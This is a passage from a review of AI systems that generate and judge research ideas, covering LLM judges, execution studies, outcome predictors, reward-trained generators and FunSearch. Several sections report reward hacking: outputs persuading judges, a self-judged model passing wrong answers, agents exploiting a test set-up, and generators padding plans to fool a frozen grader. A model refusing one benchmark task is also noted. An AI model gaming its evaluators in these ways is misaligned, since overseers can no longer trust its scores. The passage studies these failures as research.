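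There is much less evidence on whether extra rounds make a proposal worse. ResearchAgent's scores levelled off after three revisions, but its own model gave those scores. The three students who rated MOOSE's hypotheses saw clear gains over two rounds and little after that. Li and colleagues found that both models and people rated papers higher after revisions based on model reviews. In training, where the pressure to satisfy the judge is stronger, *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports outputs that led the judge to supply the missing idea itself. The claim that human ratings eventually fall as the judge's scores rise is still based mainly on the essays, not on research ideas.

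### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to use one judge for revision and another for the final evaluation. The evaluating judge should see only the finished proposal, since GPT-3.5 without the conversation graded the essays much as people did. This requires one more model call per idea. Yang and Shi tried a second judge by having GPT-6 Astra rate the claims from the first loop. It still gave them higher marks for novelty but lower marks for quality, so their total barely rose. Using a second judge removed most of the apparent gain but did not show how many more of the claims were false.

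A second judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small model judged its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted, with instructions that kept it from reasoning at length. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after the training than before. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from all three families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

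The quality-plus-error model shows why panels have a limit. If k judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of four independent judges reduces the error variance to 0.25 and raises the expected quality of the best of 100 ideas from 1.8 to 2.2. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality is only 2.0, and adding more judges barely helps. Four judges cost four times as much as one in either case. Judges built on different models are better value than several copies of one model, though Zhou's results show that different models still share blind spots.

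Changing how the judge works can do more than adding judges. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A research idea has no single right answer, so the closest equivalent is the stricter novelty test for IdeaScientist, in which a model worked out its own solutions before comparing the proposal with them. Smaller changes also help. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced their preference for their own model's answers by an average of 31.5%. Soumik combined a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and a second call with the answers in reverse order. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 7.5 percentage points, to 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

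Hidden criteria prevent a generator from tailoring its ideas to them. For example, a designer could let the critic comment on clarity and novelty, and separately run a hidden check of whether the experiment could detect a failure. But the generator then gets no help with whatever the check covers, so a fixable weakness may survive every round. The check also has to stay hidden. If the designer keeps adjusting the system until it passes, the check becomes part of the feedback loop. An agent with access to tools may also find the check itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs that exploited the test set-up scored 100% on a contract-analysis task, but the same system scored 68.1% in a cleaned environment without tools.

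Early stopping limits the damage but does not improve the judge. When Gao and colleagues penalised the generator for moving away from its starting point, the effect was much like ending training sooner. Stopping when the judge's score levels off is a poor rule, because in the GPT-3.5 essay experiment the score was still high after the human ratings had begun to fall. Limiting revision to one or two rounds takes little compute and fits what the students saw with MOOSE, but it would have cut off the later gains in the GPT-4 essays. Keeping every draft takes almost no extra resources and lets a separate judge choose an earlier one.

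Human spot checks are the most informative remedy and the most expensive. An expert could compare first and final drafts in random order, without knowing which is which. The computer science professor who checked ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about five hours for 30 pairs. The final draft would have to win at least 21 of 30 pairs for a statistically significant result, so a check of that size can detect only a large improvement. Experts also disagree about untested ideas, so several should judge each pair if the budget allows.

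The pairs should be new each time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set of cases. On the full set, it matched them on 51.9%.

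## What happened when ideas were carried out, 2025 to 2026

Testing a judge's opinion of an idea requires someone to do the research. Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from their 2024 ratings study, in which reviewers had scored AI proposals as more novel than human ones. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

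### The execution study

Participants said which of the seven topics they preferred, and the team gave each of them a random idea from their preferred topics. If participants had chosen which ideas to carry out, the weakest ones might have gone untested. They had three months to run the proposed experiments and write a short paper. The team paid them $20 an hour and a $600 bonus for finishing, covered all computing costs, and let them publish the work afterwards. Projects took 103 hours on average.

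Participants could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They often changed the dataset, the model or the details of the prompts, and made slightly more changes per project for AI ideas than for human ones (an average of 3.1 against 2.9). The team dropped one other project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the details of the method.

Four or five reviewers scored each project from 1 to 10, with access to both the paper and the code. They spent about 52 minutes on each review, compared with half an hour per proposal in the earlier study.

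| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points, and their scores on the other three measures fell by almost nothing. The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, and this larger fall was statistically significant on all four.

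The rankings also reversed, with AI ideas scoring higher than human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. This reversal is less certain than the fall, because none of the differences after execution is significant when each idea counts as one data point. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the first test is safer, and it leaves open whether the AI ideas were worse after execution.

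Some of the fall was probably due to chance in which ideas participants received. In the full 2024 study, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 0.3 to 0.4 points more effective than the human ones. Among the 43 ideas that participants carried out, the expected lead was almost 1.2 points. If some of these AI ideas had generous reviewers the first time, their scores would have dropped the second time whatever the experiments found. Measured from the lead in the full study, the AI ideas' effectiveness relative to the human ideas fell by about one point instead of 1.8, which is still a large drop.

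Novelty scores may have dropped because the second group of reviewers, who had more time and a full paper to read, recognised more earlier work. The experiments themselves cannot have made the methods less new. Experts in the plagiarism audit, who spent an hour or more on each document, also found more overlap than ordinary reviewers did.

For most qualities, scores given before execution correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to score lower for excitement once someone had tried them.

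### What reviewers had missed

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper for any conference if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all if they failed. Once there were results, almost every reviewer discussed them. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt for empathy.

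Other criticisms had less to do with the results. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about weak baselines, unusual metrics and the cost of running a method, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked. Some of these faults were probably already visible in the proposals, so a critic that checked for them directly might catch some of them without anyone running an experiment.

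Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to evaluate the outputs, but the participants used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas was changed this way. For "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", a reviewer of the proposal had praised the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. The participant used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the project for its lack of human evaluation. These substitutions explain little of the overall result, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left out all six.

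The researchers who carried out the AI ideas were more experienced than the other group, with a median of 11 papers against five, but they spent an average of 19 fewer hours on the work. Reviewers rated the two groups almost the same for code quality and for how faithfully they followed the proposals, so careless execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation.

Like the 2024 study, this one covers only prompting methods, and the agent never revised its proposals. It is strong evidence that reviewers can overrate untested AI ideas, but it does not test whether several rounds of feedback would have improved those ideas.

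### Predicting which idea will work

At 100 hours per idea, carrying out hundreds of proposals to find the good ones is impractical. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can predict the results instead. The system receives two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which will do better on most of a given set of benchmarks.

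The researchers took the ideas and results from AI conference papers. They paired only ideas from the same paper, so that both had been through the same tests, and required at least three benchmarks. This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds the error rate in a random sample fell from 11% to 2.5%.

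A model could get the right answer on this task from published results in its training data. To prevent that, every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The system could search only for related papers published before that date, and the idea descriptions left out all results.

GPT-4.1 predicted 77% of the test pairs correctly after further training on the 6,000 older pairs, and about 51% without that training. Wen and colleagues describe 51% as no better than guessing, but random answers would have scored only 25%, because each model saw every pair in both orders and had to answer correctly both times.

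In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 without the extra training, adding the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42.0% to 38.8%, while adding summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0%. ResearchAgent and many other idea generators read only abstracts, which often leave out comparisons with other methods and tests of individual components.

Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, so the best version outputs only a verdict. The verdict can help with choosing between proposals, but it contains no feedback a generator could use to revise one.

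A model could also do well on these data by taking a shortcut and picking the newer idea, because authors usually publish a new method when it has beaten the older ones. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, and the model had only a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. The model may use some of these cues, but they cannot account for most of its success.

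### Experts and unpublished ideas

For comparison with the trained system, 25 researchers predicted the results of 45 pairs on language-processing topics. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. The difference is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. Even when Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate person on each topic, the human score rose to just 60.0%.

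Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right only about half the time, so their shared intuitions were evidently a poor guide to results. A model could therefore score well on a test that uses expert preferences as the correct answers and still be bad at predicting which proposals would work. One such test is TASTE, which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built from AI safety researchers' choices between research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with TASTE's labels 77% of the time.

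Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas from the execution study. They paired each idea with the baseline from its own experiments and had 33 pairs after removing ties. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

This small test is closer than the much larger one to how an ideation system would use the predictions. Such a system generates many ideas that will fail, but published papers seldom feature a new method that failed. A predictor trained on published comparisons may have learned to tell a good method from a better one, but it has seen few examples of methods that weren't worth carrying out.

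*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its results from public leaderboards instead. The smaller models it trained matched or outperformed leading general-purpose models. However, the study covered only language processing and did not measure how much the models' rankings would improve an ideation system.

### Choosing one experiment after another

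In both studies, the method was fixed before the first result came in, whereas researchers normally change their plans as they learn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this part of research. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark measures the last two.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total. Because every participant uses the same coding agent, differences in programming skill should not affect the scores.

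During a run, the model receives scores on one dataset, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge its final submission on another that it never sees. Text-based judging often lacks this separation between revision and final evaluation.

Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

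The main measure compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score s:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach s / model's hours to reach s

Jaffe and Sherburn set s to the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores, and count the lower scorer's whole time budget as the time needed to reach it. If the expert uses all 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2.

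Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on only the other seven gave almost the same multiplier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

A compute multiplier of 2.3 means that the model reached a given result faster, not that its final result was 2.3 times as good. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

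### How this differs from having an idea

Choosing an experiment is like proposing a small research idea, because both require guessing what will work from what others have tried. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation between runs would allow. These models had no special training for the task, unlike GPT-4.1 in the study by Wen and colleagues.

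More thinking between experiments may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, it often wrote numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. It was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval includes no improvement.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from chance variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Without this check, an agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some that are due to chance.

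TasteVal supplies the problem, so the model does not have to find a question worth asking, explain why the answer matters or show that nobody has answered it. The model also gets a fast and accurate score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 may also be too low as a comparison with people, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

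Success also didn't require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for precedents to 540 of the models' final submissions. Many tuned an existing recipe or combined published components, some modified a component, and none contained an essential part that was entirely new. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 72% combined existing components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. The tasks evidently rewarded good choices among known methods, so the results don't show whether the models could invent a new one.

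### Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory

Biological hypotheses take longer to test, and the published tests are individual cases that lack the random assignment used in the execution study. Three well-known cases involve Google's Co-Scientist.

In the first, experts asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, then reviewed its suggestions and chose which to test. Gottweis and colleagues report that some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at concentrations doctors could realistically use. They describe several candidates, including KIRA6 and leflunomide, as completely new suggestions for the disease. This is a useful early result, but many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. Because experts chose which drugs to test, it is also hard to know how much of the success was due to the system's own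 ranking.

The second case was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Scientists asked how epigenetic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, help create the cells that form scars. Co-Scientist proposed three targets for treatment. Gottweis and colleagues report that drugs aimed at the proposed targets reduced fibrosis in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

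The Digital Speaker's *AI 'Superpowers' or Just a Super Search Engine?*, a short commentary, objects that researchers had already studied all the treatments. The claim about new targets could still hold, since a familiar drug's effect can have a new explanation. But if earlier work had linked a drug to fibrosis, its target would have been a fairly obvious one to investigate.

In the third case, which concerned bacteria, the laboratory work came first. Some pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells made from their own genes. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why one family of these elements appears in so many species. Each phage, a virus that infects bacteria, can enter only a narrow range of them. The team's experiments had shown that the shells attach to tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different bacteria.

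The scientists already knew the answer when they chose the question. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says they had thought about the topic for more than ten years and recently tested it in unpublished experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines AI agents and the new validation bottleneck in science*, Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's result. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

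However, the system had an important clue. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, reports that Co-Scientist had received the team's 2023 paper on the same family of elements. That paper already described how the elements take tails from phages. The system still had to infer that tails from different phages would let the elements enter different species. The team had not published that inference, but it is a much shorter step than solving the puzzle from the beginning. Also, a single question chosen by people who know the answer can't show how often the system's first explanation is right.

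### Robin and a second round of drugs

Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, goes further than Co-Scientist by using laboratory results to propose its next hypotheses. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, compared ten possible mechanisms and selected one. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears waste by absorbing it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin's hypothesis was that drugs that increase this process could treat the disease.

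Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, suggested 30 existing drug candidates and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model. The researchers tested the top five. They gave the cells fluorescent beads to absorb instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin recommended, because the beads were easier to obtain. One drug, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, which helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

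Based on these results, Robin recommended measuring which genes the drug affected. This revealed a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells remove fats. Robin also used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but 1.75-fold in a human analysis, so the size of its effect is unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts must choose which cells to count in this kind of experiment, and that their choices can affect the conclusion. Both analyses support the hypothesis, but someone deciding whether to develop the drug would need to know which figure is more accurate.

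Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, though they acknowledge that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye. Robin's search had also found a paper in which Y-27632, another ROCK inhibitor, improved phagocytosis in this type of cell from human donors. The hypothesis resembled Swanson's link between Raynaud's and fish oil, because Robin combined papers connecting the disease to poor phagocytosis with work connecting phagocytosis to a ROCK inhibitor. Moving from Y-27632 to ripasudil was a smaller step, since both act on the same enzyme, but it led to a drug that doctors already use in the eye.

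The *Nature* version of *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) includes a test in cells taken directly from human retinas. Nature Asia notes that any treatment would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observes that the Robin and Co-Scientist papers mostly present simple hypotheses that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. These hypotheses suit the available tests because a laboratory can add an existing drug to cells and measure the effect within days, whereas a new theory of the disease might take years to test.

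Robin's second round is one of the few clear examples of laboratory results changing what an agent proposed next. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the evidence for this full cycle in biomedicine as still often anecdotal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check thousands of candidates almost as soon as an agent produces them, but a biomedical agent may wait weeks for one result, which may be ambiguous.

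## Training idea generators on feedback, 2024 to 2026

Most of the systems described so far use feedback to revise or select ideas and leave the generator unchanged. Developers who train the generator itself often fine-tune it on papers first, then use reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning teaches the model by example. The developers collect pairs of texts, each containing an earlier paper x and an idea y that a later paper built on it. They then adjust the parameters θ to make the real idea more probable, which means lowering

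loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th word of the idea. The generator learns the form and typical content of research ideas. But the loss only measures how well it predicts the words of one particular idea, so an equally good idea in different words counts as a mistake.

Reinforcement learning works on ideas that the generator writes itself. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

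1. The generator writes a group of ideas for the same prompt.
2. A judge gives each idea a reward r<sub>i</sub>.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. It adjusts the parameters so that ideas with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A become less likely.

If four ideas earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their values of A are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Nobody has to write a better idea or explain what was good about the best one. But ideas are compared only within their group, so if all four are bad, training still reinforces the least bad. GRPO limits the size of each update to keep the model from changing too quickly, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict the reward instead of using the group's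 average.

### Separate rewards for three qualities

In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained small open models with separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ideas that Llama 3 had extracted from ICLR papers, each paired with the earlier paper that seemed most important to it. They then trained three reward models on 3,271 conference papers with published reviews. Some of the novelty labels were human reviewers' scores, but Llama 3 inferred the other novelty labels and all the feasibility and effectiveness labels from the papers and reviews.

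They also gave the generator a controller for each quality, which works like a dial. It changes the output M of a layer inside the model to

M′ = M + εWM

Training sets the matrix W, and the user chooses ε. At zero the controller does nothing. Turning up the novelty controller had a clear cost:

| Novelty weight | Novelty score | Feasibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
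| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

In the 2024 study of human and AI proposals, reviewers' scores for novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated. Both results can be true, since two qualities may vary independently across a set of ideas and still conflict when a system optimizes heavily for one of them.

The best version varied the controllers from sentence to sentence, for example by emphasising novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan. Li and Chen use this project to show how little information a score alone provides. They write that a loop that receives only "5.7 vs 5.3" will respond with a better reward or a bigger model, since the scores don't show that methods and experiments need different treatment.

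Fifteen experts rated ideas based on 30 papers. Llama 2's overall score was 4.4 after fine-tuning, 5.3 after reinforcement learning, and 5.6 with the varying controllers. The same system built on Llama 3 scored 5.8, compared with 5.2 for ResearchAgent. However, the controllers did not improve the experts' ratings for effectiveness, which were 5.5 for Llama 3 without them and 5.4 with them.

The reward models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.74 for novelty, 0.77 for effectiveness and 0.83 for feasibility. These correlations are much higher than those of most model judges in earlier sections, but the test may have been easier. It mixed ideas from a model that had only been fine-tuned with ideas from fully trained ones, so the reward models could do well by telling the two groups apart. Ideas could also score well without much detail. One method in the paper's examples scored 6.8 for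 effectiveness, though its description mentions "minimal communication protocols and enhanced environmental feedback" without explaining what the enhanced feedback is.

### Rubrics from published papers

A judge that scores every proposal on the same three questions can easily miss what matters for a particular problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives each problem its own rubric, or list of requirements. The generator receives a research goal and writes a plan for reaching it. The human researcher still decides whether the goal is new and worth pursuing.

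Goel and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and write a goal, a rubric and a reference solution for each. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best version and cut the rubric to ten items. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools, by learning from the models' own attempts. The rubric included the goal's requirement that the system be fully automated. It also required a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions, which was not in the goal.

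For the fictional project on trial summaries, a rubric based on the chain-of-verification paper might require the model to check its summary without seeing that summary. The generator would have to come up with this requirement without being shown it.

The grader is a frozen copy of the generator, with the parameters the generator had before training. It has the rubric and the reference solution, so it can recognise a missing step that it might not have thought of itself. Freezing it also keeps the standard from shifting as the generator changes. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not costing more than necessary. The reward is

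reward = satisfied items / all items − penalty

The penalty applies to plans longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. In early experiments without a length limit, plans grew much longer because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy an item.

Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. Twenty-five experts then compared its plans for 100 new goals with the untrained model's plans. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison.

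| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that training can improve research proposals, because the people judging them had no part in the reward. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the untrained one twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The comparison included no human-written plans, and nobody carried out the plans.

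The low feasibility score is probably due to the grader used in training. As training went on, this frozen grader scored the plans steadily higher for keeping cost and effort down, while Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores were not part of the reward, scored them lower. The generator was evidently learning to make plans look efficient to a grader that judged efficiency poorly.

Over-optimisation appeared in the overall score too. The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but from about step 120 Claude's scores no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the grader's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results. They could stop early because they had a stronger judge, but a company training the most capable model available would not have one and would need human experts.

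In tests with a smaller model, fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the share of rubric items satisfied, as judged by Claude, from 12.0% to 3.4%. The fine-tuned model copied the solutions' style, even their first word, but missed requirements stated in the goal. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 29.7%. The reference solutions were poor examples to imitate because they were often vague and satisfied only 24.1% of rubric items themselves. Li and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but mainly to teach the format before reinforcement learning.

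The score fell to about 20% when the grader had only the general guidelines or only the specific rubric.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on goals from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight subjects. Three leading models judged the resulting plans and scored them 12% to 22% higher than plans from the untrained model. The model trained on medical goals did better on the preprint goals than the model trained on preprints. This suggests that much of what the generator learned was general, such as covering every requirement and justifying each step, rather than knowledge of a field. The three judges' majority verdict agreed only modestly with the human experts' verdict, at 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

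### Citations as a measure of taste

Rubrics reward a good plan for a goal that someone else has chosen. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to choose good goals as well. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations.

The researchers first trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. From 2.1 million papers, they assembled 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had significantly more citations. The judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. As in the test by Wen and colleagues, it had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

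This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more general model. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, newer than any in its training data. It also predicted which conference submissions had received better reviews with 88.5% accuracy.

The judge could have learned to recognise popular topics or well-known research groups. Tong and colleagues tested this with pairs of papers linked to the same academic and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by at least eight percentage points, so these shortcuts explain at most part of the gain. In one published example, the judge correctly ranks a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on synthetic data, partly because methods for synthetic data change quickly. This is a reasonable basis for predicting citations, but weak evidence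 that the algorithm is good.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up. It writes a group of G ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

r<sub>i</sub> = wins<sub>i</sub> / (G − 1)

Three leading models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training, and a majority chose the later ones 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about three quarters of the gain did not depend on citation data. Much of the gain may have come from learning to write ideas that language models tend to choose.

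No person rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The judge was also trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually mention how well a method worked. A generated abstract can include similar claims without any experiment behind them. Wen and colleagues removed results from the descriptions they used to train their predictor, so it is a closer match for untested proposals.

Using citations as a reward also favours work that other researchers are ready to use, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations for years. Training a generator to maximise early citations would do little to encourage ideas like Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, which connected findings from two groups of researchers who did not read each other's work.

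### Proposals that a program can score

In some fields, a computer can measure a proposal's quality directly. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used such measurements in their system, FunSearch, to find new mathematical results. FunSearch does not train the language model, but it shows what feedback can achieve when the evaluator makes no errors.

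One of their problems was to find the largest cap set in a grid with three positions along each dimension. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the largest has four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points and nobody knows how large a cap set can be, but a program can count the points in a proposed set and check every possible line.

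FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large set. People write most of this program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The system then works as follows:

1. It picks two earlier functions, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt from worse to better.
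2. The model writes a new function that continues the sequence.
3. The program runs with the new function, and its score is the size of the resulting set.
4. The system discards functions that fail and stores the rest.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, to maintain variety. It regularly empties the worst half and restarts each emptied island with a copy of a top function from a surviving island.

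After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The language model did not need to be especially strong, because the evaluator caught every mistake. If a score is quality plus error, as in the earlier model, the error here is zero, so more attempts cannot favour an overrated answer.

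The score showed which program was best, but people still had to work out why it was good. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates in the same way, so they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. By their account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this smaller search quickly found much larger sets and led to the biggest improvement in the bound in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025) later used the same symmetry to reach 2.2203.

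AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, can rewrite longer programs in any language. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists its applications to data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design. Other groups have built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out that newer models may have seen FunSearch's winning program in training, so repeating an old record is weaker evidence than beating it.

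*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's user usually has to supply the evaluator. Supplying it can be a large part of the research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often had to see a bad solution before realising what they had failed to specify. The evaluator also does not measure whether the problem was worth solving.

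### Experiments as a reward

In machine-learning research, an experiment can serve as the evaluator. Each trial in the human execution study took about 100 hours. Si, Yang and colleagues automated such trials in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) so that a generator could learn from thousands of them.

Their executor takes an idea in ordinary language and has a language model write ten versions of the necessary code changes. It uses the first version that fits the existing program, runs the experiment on a cluster of AI chips, and returns the result. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got over 90% of their own ideas to run on one of the two research problems.

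That problem was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight H100 chips. The reward was 1 divided by the model's prediction error. The other problem was to improve GRPO itself by finding a better way to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The reward was the share of test problems the model solved.

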